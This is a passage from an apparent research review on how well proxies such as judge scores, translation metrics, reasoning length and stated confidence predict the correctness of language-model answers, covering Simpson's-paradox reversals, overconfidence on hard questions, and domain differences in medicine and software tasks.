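- Group by system: a correlation among the M translations by each system, averaged over systems.

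Grouping by item gives the within-question comparison, which removes differences in difficulty between segments. Grouping by system removes differences between systems but not differences in difficulty. Most tests of a language model's confidence amount to grouping by system, because they use one model and one answer per question.

Grouping by item is also flawed, because ties in a metric's scores can inflate its average correlation. If a metric gives every translation of a segment the same score, the correlation for that segment is undefined, and in practice evaluators leave the segment out of the average. Deutsch and colleagues rounded one strong metric's scores into a few wide bands, which created ties mostly where the translations were hard to tell apart. The metric's average correlation rose by a large margin because the difficult segments were left out.

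#### Sentinel metrics

In 2024 Perrella and colleagues built "sentinel" metrics to detect when a metric can score well without assessing translation quality. Each sentinel is a model trained on human ratings but given only part of the usual input: the source text alone, a human reference translation alone, or the candidate translation alone. The first two never receive the translation they score, so they give the same score to every translation of a segment. Any agreement they show with human ratings comes from predicting which segments are hard to translate well.

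Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, report how the sentinels did on the English–German part of the 2024 competition:

| Metric | No grouping | Grouped by item |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET, a leading metric | 0.459 (1st of 26) | 0.404 (2nd) |
| Candidate-only sentinel | 0.306 (10th) | 0.298 (11th) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.262 (13th) | 0 (last) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.246 (15th) | 0 (last) |
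| BERTScore | 0.201 (18th) | 0.229 (18th) |
| BLEU | 0.149 (22nd) | 0.196 (22nd) |

When translations of different segments are pooled, the scores of a program with no access to the translation correlate better with human ratings than BLEU scores do. BLEU, which compares the translation with a reference, was the standard metric for years. Grouping by segment removes the program's correlation completely. The leading metric's correlation drops only slightly, so most of its pooled correlation did not come from differences in difficulty. Other metrics lose more, and metametrics_qe falls from 5th to 19th. But each correlation within a segment is based on only 21 to 26 translations, and Dilanni and Deutsch warn that one outlier can distort it.

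The source-only sentinel works as a difficulty estimator. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), its scores correlated with measured difficulty at 0.235, compared with 0.090 for GPT-4o when the researchers asked it to judge difficulty from the source text. The highest possible correlation using the source text alone was 0.404.

The candidate-only sentinel is more troubling because it keeps its rank after grouping, even though it cannot check whether a translation matches the source. Dilanni and Deutsch suggest that it mainly picks up fluency and style, which vary between translations of the same segment. A within-question comparison corrects for difficulty, but a proxy can still score well by tracking some other property that correlates with quality.

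Dilanni and Deutsch propose a measure that keeps the comparison within segments without computing many small correlations. It takes the score difference between every two translations of the same segment, pools the differences from all segments, and computes one correlation between the metric's differences and the human ones. The source- and reference-only sentinels score 0 on it, and the candidate-only sentinel falls to 16th.

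Pairwise accuracy, which Deutsch and colleagues proposed to deal with ties, is the share of pairs that a metric orders correctly or correctly calls a tie. The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so it is right whenever the human raters also saw a tie, which happened in 42.9% of pairs. BLEU scores 43.1%. A reader who did not know about the sentinel would take an accuracy of 43% as a sign of some ability to judge translations.

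### Reasoning length

Length is different because it may become more useful as questions get harder. Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, at length before they answer. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from ten such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They used 300 questions from US mathematics competitions, 50 at each of six human-assigned difficulty levels, and the 198 science questions in GPQA Diamond.

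The researchers controlled for question difficulty by subtracting each question's mean length from the length of its traces, and did the same with correctness. They left out questions that a model always got right or always got wrong, because these have no mix of right and wrong attempts to compare.

For most models, shorter traces were still more often right on both sets of questions. In mathematics, the relationship was most consistent at levels 4 to 6, the hardest three. Results were mixed on easier questions, where longer traces sometimes did better for some of the DeepSeek models. Preferring the shortest answer could therefore be sensible across a whole test but wrong for these models on the easier questions.

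Feng and colleagues explain that a model can solve an easy question in many ways, so length matters less. Part of the pattern may be statistical, because models rarely fail easy questions. That leaves fewer questions with both right and wrong traces, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. Level 1 had so few of these questions that the researchers excluded it.

Length seems to predict errors because long traces contain more failed attempts. In all ten models, the share of steps in branches that the model later abandoned predicted errors more consistently than length did. Removing the failed branches from incorrect traces also made the models substantially more accurate, so the branches themselves seem to contribute to errors. Length would then be a proxy for the share of abandoned steps, and could stop predicting errors if developers trained models to write shorter traces without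 lowering that share.

The advantage on hard questions probably disappears on the hardest ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) measured length relative to a question's correct answers and found that it mattered mostly on questions the model could sometimes solve. On the hardest questions, accuracy was low at every length. Feng and colleagues would not have seen this because they excluded questions that a model never solved.

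#### Comparing questions instead of attempts

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, studied response length both across and within questions. They took ten samples per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models on school arithmetic (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH). Across questions, the correlation between length and accuracy ranged from −0.16 to −0.72, depending on the model and test. On MATH, one model's correct answers averaged 2,460 tokens and its incorrect answers averaged 6,106.

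Within a question, the relationship between length and accuracy was weaker and nonlinear. Su and colleagues ranked each question's ten answers by length and calculated the accuracy at each rank. In three of the four combinations of model and test, accuracy rose with length, peaked at the second- or fourth-shortest answer, and then fell. In the fourth combination, the shortest answers were the most accurate. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found the same rise and fall for Qwen3 and gpt-oss on a harder mathematics competition. This pattern is compatible with the negative correlations in Feng and colleagues' study, because a single correlation coefficient is negative if most traces lie on the falling side of the peak.

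The large figures across questions overstate what length reveals about a single attempt. They partly reflect differences in question difficulty, and *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that solution length was often the strongest signal of difficulty on the same competition questions that Feng and colleagues used. The test set-up probably also inflated the figures. Su and colleagues stopped every answer at 8,000 tokens, and wrong answers averaged over 6,000, so many must have been cut off before the model reached a result.

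Length is not a reliable measure of difficulty either. One of the two small models averaged 5,846 tokens on MATH questions that both models failed in all ten attempts, but 6,646 tokens on questions that only the other model always failed. It wrote less on questions it never solved than on questions it sometimes solved, a pattern Su and colleagues call underthinking.

### Cases where the sign reverses

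The correlation for judge scores is weaker within questions than in the pooled data, and the source-only sentinel's correlation disappears. Pooling also exaggerates the correlation for length, but it keeps its sign within questions in most models, so none of the three proxies shows an overall reversal.

True reversals are easier to find in data about human answers. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, studied Stack Exchange, where the person who asks a question can accept one answer as the best. Among 110 possible pairs of variables, they found seven in which the first variable's relationship with acceptance disappeared or reversed once they split the data by the second.

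In one case, among sessions of the same length, each successive answer a user wrote was less likely to be accepted. When sessions of all lengths were pooled, later answers were more likely to be accepted, as if users improved with practice. The trend reverses because users who write many answers in a session have more of them accepted from the start, and most sessions are short (7.2 million had one answer and 2.6 million had two). One-answer sessions therefore make up most of the average for first answers but none of the average for second answers.

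In another study, users who had written more answers did better overall, but they did worse than users with the same reputation who had written fewer, except at very high reputations. Reputation is earned partly by writing answers, so a user who reached the same score with fewer of them probably writes better ones. Grouping users by reputation can therefore create a relationship, as sorting the cards by dirtiness does in Simpson's example, and the result does not show that experience makes answers worse. Askers also choose which answer to accept, and the accepted answer need not be correct.

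In language-model evaluation, the clearest reversal comes from *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026), which tested whether the similarity of two African languages inside a model predicts how well training on one carries over to the other when the task is finding names in text. The correlation was −0.18 when the three models were pooled, but +0.37, +0.51 and +0.60 within the individual models. An evaluator who relied on the pooled correlation would have chosen the worst training languages. The pooled correlation was negative because the model with the highest average similarity score had the lowest accuracy, and this difference between models outweighed the positive relationship within each one.

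*Structure, Association, and Decision Value* also reports that one internal signal's correlation with a measure based on correctness changed sign, from +0.050 to −0.027, after controlling for language. Both correlations are too close to zero for the signal to be useful.

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compared models' confidence with the faithfulness of their reasoning, meaning whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer. The two correlated at −0.97 across languages but at −0.01 within a language. The researchers call this Simpson's paradox, though they note that the relationship mostly disappears within a language instead of reversing.

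| Case | Groups | Pooled | Within groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge scores, chat (Landesberg) | prompts | 0.47 | 0.27 | weaker |
| Judge scores, mathematics (Landesberg) | questions | 0.38 | 0.30 | weaker |
| Source-only sentinel (Dilanni and Deutsch) | segments | 0.262 | 0 | disappears |
| Confidence and faithfulness (*The Reliance Hypothesis*) | languages | −0.97 (language averages) | −0.01 | disappears |
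| Answer position (Alipourfard and colleagues) | session lengths | positive | negative | reverses |
| Language similarity (*Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?*) | models | −0.18 | 0.37 to 0.60 | reverses |
| Internal signal (*Structure, Association, and Decision Value*) | languages | 0.050 | −0.027 | reverses, near zero |

None of these cases shows higher stated confidence or a higher judge's score predicting correct answers in the pooled data but wrong answers within questions. There is better evidence that high values of a proxy can predict wrong answers on one hard set of questions, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's high confidence did on specialist medical questions.

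A proxy's correlation with correctness can change sign between two sets of questions even when the proxy itself behaves the same way. *Answer or Defer?* (2026) makes this point about models that answer yes-or-no questions about brain scans. Suppose a model states 90% confidence whenever it answers yes and 70% whenever it answers no. If every scan in a test shows a tumour, yes is always right and confidence correlates positively with correctness. If no scan shows one, the correlation is negative. In both tests, the model's confidence depends only on which answer it gives, not on how likely that answer is to be right. The study therefore splits the covariance between confidence and correctness into a part between the two answers and a part within each answer. Only the within-answer part can show that confidence tracks errors, and it is zero for any test in which every question has the same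 correct answer.

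## Overconfidence and question difficulty

A model's stated confidence tends to be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Psychologists, who first studied this pattern in people, call it the hard-easy effect.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1977), in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?*, asked people whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia, and how likely each judgement was to be correct. People were right 53% of the time, about chance, but their confidence averaged 68%. When they predicted whether stocks would rise or fall, they were right 47% of the time and 65% confident. On two-option general-knowledge questions, people were overconfident on sets where they got less than about 75% right and underconfident on easier sets.

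### The regression explanation

The effect does not require any special tendency to overrate oneself on hard questions. It appears whenever confidence falls by less than accuracy does. Suppose that mean confidence on a set of questions follows a straight line:

confidence = a + b × accuracy

Here b is the number of points by which confidence falls when accuracy falls by one point. Subtracting accuracy from both sides gives

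overconfidence = a − (1 − b) × accuracy

If b is 1, overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty. If b is less than 1, each point of lost accuracy adds 1 − b points of overconfidence. With a = 37.5 and b = 0.5:

- Easy questions: accuracy 95%, confidence 85%, overconfidence −10 points.
- Hard questions: accuracy 55%, confidence 65%, overconfidence +10 points.

The sign changes where accuracy equals a / (1 − b), which is 75% here.

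We can expect b to be below 1 because confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy. When one noisy quantity predicts another, the predictions stay closer to the average than the true values do, an effect called regression to the mean. Michael and colleagues favour the same explanation for language models.

Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out exactly when the effect occurs. Take several tests with accuracy d and mean confidence f, and let r be the correlation between the two and s_d and s_f their standard deviations. Then

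Cov(d, f − d) = s_d × (r × s_f − s_d)

The hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between overconfidence and accuracy. It appears whenever r × s_f is smaller than s_d, where r is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across tests, and s_f and s_d are their respective standard deviations. Since r cannot exceed 1, the effect appears whenever confidence varies less between tests than accuracy does. Someone who fills in confidence at random shows the effect, because r is then zero. So does someone whose every stated probability is exactly right, because luck changes the score on a finite test without changing confidence. Merkle concludes that the effect cannot help psychologists choose between theories of how people form confidence.

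### How much of the effect is an artefact

Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the effect in human data comes from how researchers measure it, and they corrected for two measurement problems.

Luck can create the appearance of a hard-easy effect, as Merkle's example shows. Suppose four people each have a true accuracy of 75% and a confidence of 75%. On one test, two of them happen to score 80% and the other two 70%. The first two now look underconfident by 5 points and the others overconfident by 5, so the data show a perfect hard-easy effect even though everyone's confidence matches their true accuracy. This happens because the same score, raised or lowered by luck, is used to measure both difficulty and overconfidence.

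The limits of the scale also bias reported confidence. When a question has two options, people report confidence between 50% and 100%, so random error can only lower the report of someone who feels certain and only raise the report of someone who is guessing. This produces underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones.

Juslin and colleagues applied the corrections to 17 samples from their own laboratory. To remove the effect of luck, they split the questions and used one part to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence. To remove the scale-end effect, they estimated the size of people's random slips and subtracted the slope these slips would cause.

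| Data | Change in overconfidence per point of accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | −0.63 |
| Corrected for scale ends | −0.41 |
| Corrected for luck | −0.42 |
| Corrected for both | −0.20 (±0.27) |

After both corrections, the slope no longer differed reliably from zero. But the interval runs from −0.47 to +0.07, so the data don't rule out a sizeable effect either. Juslin and colleagues also accept that some topics may have a low accuracy and a relatively high confidence every time someone tests them, and they regard this as a more genuine form of the effect. (Part of the overconfidence in older studies had another source, the choice of misleading questions.)

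The two corrections, for slips in reporting and for luck, matter differently when confidence is used as a quality proxy. Juslin and colleagues wanted to know whether people's thinking is biased, so they treated slips in reporting as noise to remove. But an evaluator uses the reported confidence itself, so if slips near the end of the scale raise it on hard questions, the evaluator still has a number that is too high. Luck is a problem for both, because it can create an effect that would vanish on a second test of the same difficulty.

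### Eleven language models

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, following a plan that they had registered in advance. The overall gap of 9 points between confidence and accuracy conceals large differences between the sets, shown here as averages over the models:

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
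| LSAT-AR | logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| HaluEval | judging whether a supplied answer is true | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ | true-or-false trivia | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| LifeEval | predicting age at death | 53% | 61% | +7 |
| SciQ | multiple-choice science | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | reading comprehension | 94% | 82% | −12 |

(The last column uses unrounded figures. Weighting the sets by their number of questions gives a confidence of 81% and an accuracy of 72%, both lower than the headline figures of 88% and 79% but with the same gap.)

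The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles, but difficulty does not fully explain their overconfidence. On BoolQ they were 82% accurate and overconfident by 10 points, whereas people tend to be underconfident at that accuracy on two-option questions. HaluEval is hard to compare with the other sets because its 52% is the share of supplied answers that were true, which the researchers fixed beforehand.

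The logic puzzles allow a cleaner comparison because they were easy for some models and hard for others. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each solved more than 95% of them, and their overconfidence ranged from −15 to +4 points. The other seven solved between 29% and 45% and were overconfident by 26 to 55 points. Only 86 puzzles remained after data cleaning, but the gaps are too large to be due to chance.

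Godoy (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Alvorada-Bench*, which tested 20 models on 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. Answers that the models marked as nearly certain were right more than 90% of the time, and the models were less certain on questions they rated as difficult. But average accuracy was 81%, and Godoy gives no calibration error for the two engineering exams, where accuracy fell to 61% and 68%. The models could therefore be well calibrated over the whole test but still overconfident on its hardest part.

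### LifeEval

Because the six question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies the difficulty of a single task. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A guess within 20 years is almost sure to succeed for a man who has already reached 80, while a guess within one year will usually fail for someone whose age is unknown.

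US life tables supply the true probability that a guess is close enough. For a guess of k years and a margin of r years, it is

p(k, r) = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over ages i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that the person survives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. The best achievable score for a question is the largest p that any guess could obtain, and difficulty is 1 minus that score. If the best possible guess has a 20% chance of being close enough, the difficulty is 0.8.

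This design avoids the luck problem that Juslin and colleagues described, because accuracy is a calculated probability instead of a count of right answers, and difficulty comes from the life tables instead of the model's own score. The models' guesses averaged 53% accuracy, close to the maximum possible 57%, so their overconfidence came mostly from the probabilities they stated rather than from bad guesses.

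On the hardest questions, which had a margin of one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Between these two levels, the true probability rose by 82 points and confidence by only 46, which corresponds to a b of about 0.56 in the regression explanation.

Michael and colleagues also fitted a line for each model, predicting overconfidence from difficulty. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as it should as questions get harder. For a model that guesses well, a slope of 1 means that confidence does not respond to difficulty at all. The slope averaged 0.168 for the five models sold as reasoning models and 0.732 for the six chat models. When the best achievable probability drops by 10 points, overconfidence rises by about 1.7 points in the first group and 7.3 in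 the second.

The slopes of chat and reasoning models overlap. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of about 80%, so its confidence hardly varied with difficulty. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study counts as a chat model, had a lower slope (0.192) than Claude Sonnet 4 (0.327), which the study counts as a reasoning model.

Some models may have memorised the life tables during training. A model that checked the written reasoning found strong signs of this in 71.5% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and none of Claude Haiku 3's. Excluding these answers barely changed the average slopes (0.197 and 0.728), but it left three of the reasoning models with 45 questions or fewer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence, because it showed almost no sign of memorisation and still had a slope of 0.180.

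LifeEval probably also makes the models look better than they are, because the prompt states the margin, which makes the difficulty obvious. In most tests a model has to recognize by itself that a question is hard. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam and found that they could identify the very hardest tasks, but for the rest, their difficulty ratings barely tracked their success. Misleading information in the exam also did the most damage on problems that the models had rated as easy.

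### Level and ranking

The hard-easy effect concerns the level of confidence, which can be wrong even when confidence ranks questions correctly. If confidence followed the line in the regression example exactly, it would be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, but it would still rank sets of questions correctly by accuracy. The ranking would be lost only if the slope b fell to zero or if noise were large enough to hide the relationship.

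In LifeEval, stated confidence correlated with the true probability at 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. The reasoning models' confidence therefore separated likely successes from unlikely ones very well. This correlation compares questions of different difficulty, so it does not show whether confidence separates right from wrong answers among equally hard questions, which AUROC within a stratum measures.

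Discrimination can even improve as overconfidence grows. A model's confidence could behave like proxy A in the first section's example on easy questions (perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking) and like proxy B on hard ones (far too high but in perfect order). An evaluator who saw only the calibration gap would distrust confidence on the hard questions, where its ranking separates every error from the correct answers.

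In practice, overconfidence and the ability to tell correct answers from mistakes often get worse together. Both worsen when people compare sights or lengths that are harder to tell apart. Models' confidence also becomes less useful for separating correct answers from mistakes in some specialist medical tests. But an evaluator has to measure that loss directly, because it can't be inferred from the size of the calibration gap.

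### More reasoning

The reasoning models in LifeEval differ from the chat models in more than how long they reason. Studies that vary the amount of reasoning within one model have less consistent results.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that the Qwen3 model was significantly better calibrated with its thinking mode on than off. Ordinary chat models also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that, on questions models got wrong at every reasoning setting, calibration error rose as they reasoned more. Accuracy on those questions is zero, so the error equals the mean confidence, and the rise means the models became surer of their wrong answers. This selection leaves out all the questions that longer reasoning fixed, so calibration over the whole test could still have improved.

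Two other studies that report harm from longer reasoning are weaker evidence than they appear:

- Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with a larger thinking budget. However, its task was to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to a statement. Overrating the scientists' confidence is a different error from overrating one's own answer.
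- Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions and reported an ECE of 0.015 at the highest budget, where overconfidence was 0.245. That is impossible, because the ECE can never be smaller than the overconfidence. Their simpler figures point the other way from their title: between no reasoning and the most reasoning, accuracy rose from 46% to 74% and overconfidence halved.

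Confidence before and after reasoning may also refer to different things. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before reasoning as the chance that the model can solve the question, and confidence after reasoning as the chance that this particular answer is right. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compared the two in GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Calibration and ranking were often better after solving, but both got worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic questions, where its ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. The problem evidently persists in newer models, since GPT-5.4's ECE on logic questions was 0.483 before solving.

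Studies that also track accuracy show most clearly that level and ranking respond differently to reasoning. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on generated tasks, such as matrix multiplication, for which a program supplies every part of the correct answer. Reasoning made the answers more accurate but made confidence worse at ranking correct parts above incorrect ones. If confidence stays the same, higher accuracy narrows the overconfidence gap, so a model can look better calibrated while its confidence becomes less useful for finding the remaining errors.

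Agreement between samples shows a similar but smaller loss. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) ran the same models with thinking on and off. The AUROC of agreement was lower with thinking on at both model sizes. For the 32-billion-parameter model on unfamiliar types of question, it was 0.830 with thinking on and 0.893 with thinking off. However, thinking off was ahead on only three of the five datasets. The AUROC may be lower with thinking on because reasoning corrects the mistakes that vary between attempts, which low agreement would have exposed, and leaves the ones that a model repeats.

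## Differences between domains

A proxy can work in one domain and fail in another because it depends on a cue whose link to correctness varies by domain. Such cues include how familiar the material is to the model and how stable its answer is over repeated attempts. For example, a model tends to be confident in an answer that appeared often in its training data. This confidence is usually justified in general knowledge, where widely repeated answers are mostly right. But a specialist question may describe an unusual case for which the familiar, standard answer is wrong.

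If the cue is the only thing that connects confidence with correctness, the correlation between them is a product:

r(confidence, correctness) = r(confidence, cue) × r(cue, correctness)

Suppose a model's confidence correlates with familiarity at 0.8 in two domains. If familiarity correlates with correctness at 0.5 in the first domain and −0.25 in the second, confidence correlates with correctness at 0.40 in the first and −0.20 in the second. The model forms its confidence in the same way in both, so its answers alone would not reveal the difference. An evaluator moving from one domain to the other needs correctness labels from the new one.

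### Three medical tests

The sharpest contrast comes from *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most*, which tested whether a model's confidence can be used to decide when it should look up medical documents before answering. The researchers gave Qwen2.5-32B 500 questions from each of three tests. Their main measure of confidence was the margin, the difference in probability between the model's two most likely options.

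| Test | Options | Accuracy | AUROC of the margin | Change in accuracy with documents (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 4 | 72.2% | 0.781 | +2.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (health and biology) | 3–10 | 80.8% | 0.891 | −1.4 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist questions) | 10 | 14.8% | 0.506 | +11.2 |

The margin found errors well on the two tests where documents made little difference, but was useless on the test where they helped. The researchers think confidence reflects familiarity with general medicine, which is a poor guide to expert reasoning. They also suggest that ten options give the model more plausible wrong answers to choose from. They did not test either explanation.

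They then compared five signals on 200 MedXpertQA questions. The AUROC was 0.394 for the probability of the top option, 0.391 for the margin, 0.390 for the entropy (spread) of the option probabilities, 0.522 for agreement among five samples, and 0.391 for stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 5. Top probability, margin and entropy all come from the same option probabilities, so their similar AUROCs are not independent evidence.

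#### Conflicting values

The paper gives three AUROC values for the margin on MedXpertQA: 0.506 in the main results, 0.45 in a comparison of signals across the tests, and 0.391 in the 200-question comparison. It does not explain the differences. A rough standard error helps to show how much of the discrepancy could be chance. For a signal that carries no information and has no ties, it is

SE = √((n + 1) / (12 × n₊ × n₋))

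where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of correct and incorrect answers and n is their sum. With 500 questions and 14.8% correct, the standard error is 0.036. With 200 questions and about 15% correct, it is 0.057, so 0.391 is 1.9 standard errors below chance, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

If the 200 questions were a random part of the 500, the difference between their AUROC and the full set's would have a standard error of about 0.044. The observed gap of 0.115 is 2.6 times that, so an undocumented difference between the runs is a more likely explanation than chance. All three values indicate that a high margin is no evidence of a correct answer on this test, but only the lowest supports the stronger claim that a high margin predicts a wrong one. Some of the few correct answers will be lucky guesses, which no signal can separate from errors.

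#### Attempts to correct the signal

The paper describes five corrections but reports results for only four, alongside the uncorrected margin. The best of the four raised the AUROC on MedXpertQA from 0.506 to 0.507.

Two of the four methods could not have helped. Stretching the ranks of the scores leaves their order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.506. Reversing the order subtracts the AUROC from 1, which gives 0.494. The conflict between the paper's values matters here, because if the true value were 0.391, reversal would give a moderately useful 0.609. A third method gave more weight to questions that resembled MedQA. Its AUROC was 0.503 on MedXpertQA, and on MMLU-Pro it lowered the margin's AUROC from 0.891 to 0.160. The fourth combined reweighting with stretched ranks, and its AUROC stayed close to 0.5 at every setting tested.

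#### Five larger models

The researchers repeated the analysis with the stated confidence of five larger models, using 200 questions from each test. The standard errors below come from the formula above and are probably somewhat too large, because ties are common in stated confidence.

| Model | AUROC, MedQA | AUROC, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, MedXpertQA | Accuracy, MedXpertQA | Standard error, MedXpertQA |
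|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.869 | 0.649 | 0.614 | 57.5% | 0.041 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.842 | 0.627 | 0.538 | 45.0% | 0.041 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.815 | 0.674 | 0.532 | 31.0% | 0.044 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.461 | 0.529 | 0.493 | 30.5% | 0.044 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.542 | 0.485 | 0.408 | 41.0% | 0.042 |

On MedXpertQA, Qwen3.7-Plus is 2.8 standard errors above chance (0.5) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is 2.2 below it. The other three models are within one standard error of chance. If confidence carried no information for any of the five models, at least one would still be 2.2 or more standard errors from chance, in either direction, about 13% of the time. This one set of 200 questions therefore suggests a reversal for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but can't establish it.

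On MedQA, the stated confidence of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 was also close to chance at predicting which answers were correct, although the models answered 96% and 91% of the questions correctly. Their stated confidence seems to be a poor signal in general, so their results on MedXpertQA are weak evidence of a problem particular to specialist questions.

For the other three models, the AUROC was 0.14 to 0.22 lower on MMLU-Pro than on MedQA. Accuracy on the two tests differed by at most two points, so average difficulty cannot explain the drop. But each model made only 13 to 24 errors on MMLU-Pro, which gives standard errors of 0.06 to 0.08. The margin of the smaller Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, performed best on MMLU-Pro.

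### Factual recall and arithmetic

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter language model that Apple lets app developers run on users' devices. It measured how well several signals separated right from wrong answers on trivia (TriviaQA) and school arithmetic problems (GSM8K).

| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
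| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging in the written reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Response length | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Stated confidence failed in both domains because the model reported about 99% almost every time. Length was useless for trivia but moderately useful for arithmetic. The researchers suggest that length reflects difficulty only when the model works through a problem. A trivia answer takes a few words whether it is right or wrong, while an arithmetic problem that the model has trouble solving can produce more working. The intervals they report for hedging imply standard errors of 0.03 to 0.04, and if those for length are similar, the difference in length's usefulness between domains is about three standard errors. Hedging added nothing once they controlled for length.

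Agreement between samples worked in both domains and also helped with questions that have no right answer. On 110 questions built on a false premise, such as the existence of something fictitious, the model confidently made up an answer 69% of the time. When Pandey and colleagues had it decline to answer unless its samples agreed, this rate fell from 75.0% to 2.6% on a test set of 76 such questions. Presumably an invented answer varies between attempts because the model has no memorized fact to repeat.

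That makes the AUROC of 0.522 for agreement on MedXpertQA more informative, although it comes from a different model. Agreement can't expose an error that a model repeats, and the model in the medical study often gave the same wrong answer in all five samples.

The stability of a model's answers seems to track difficulty more consistently than token probability does. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* tested three models on multiple-choice exams, logical deduction and reading comprehension. Questions on which a model changed its answer after a harmless rewording were harder for other models in all nine combinations of model and task, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.48. The entropy of token probabilities correlated positively with difficulty in some combinations and negatively in others.

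The pattern also appears in questions without a single short answer. *OpenEstimate* (2025) asked models to estimate real-world quantities and express their uncertainty. When models expressed more uncertainty, their errors tended to be larger on data from a US health survey, but not reliably on data about salaries or private companies.

### Software tasks

In software, a common cue is whether code looks plausible. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which requires changes to several files in a real codebase and checks the result with tests. A second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success before the attempt, after seeing the finished code, or after being told to look for bugs in that code.

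| Model | Actual success | Predicted success after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after a bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In all three models, estimates made after seeing the code were slightly worse at separating success from failure. The researchers attribute this to the reviewer anchoring on how plausible the code looks and no longer accounting for how hard the task is. In one task, which involved a web browser's dark mode, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not identify the exact name of a setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a reasonable-looking patch, but the patch failed.

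The explanation makes sense, because a capable model's failed patches usually look much like its successful ones and can't be told apart by plausibility. But the evidence for it is weak. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the intervals are wide (0.49 to 0.78 for Claude Opus 4.5 before the attempt, 0.42 to 0.67 after) and no single comparison is significant. The evidence for overconfidence is much stronger than the evidence for a difference in ranking.

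Estimates made during the attempt were not much better. Confidence fell during 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's tasks and 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's, but it fell by similar amounts in successful and failed attempts. Stopping attempts when confidence fell would therefore have cut off successful ones as well as failing ones.

### Guessing who wrote a text

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six models on material chosen because the usual cue was misleading. The models had to match short answers to a question about happiness with the people who wrote them, who were 17, 28 and 45. Formal, cautious writing often comes from older people, but here the 17-year-old had written the most formal answer and the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets.

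Without background information, DeepSeek V4 attributed the 17-year-old's answer to an adult in 90% of trials, and Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o did so in 81%. Claude Fable 5 made that mistake in 8%.

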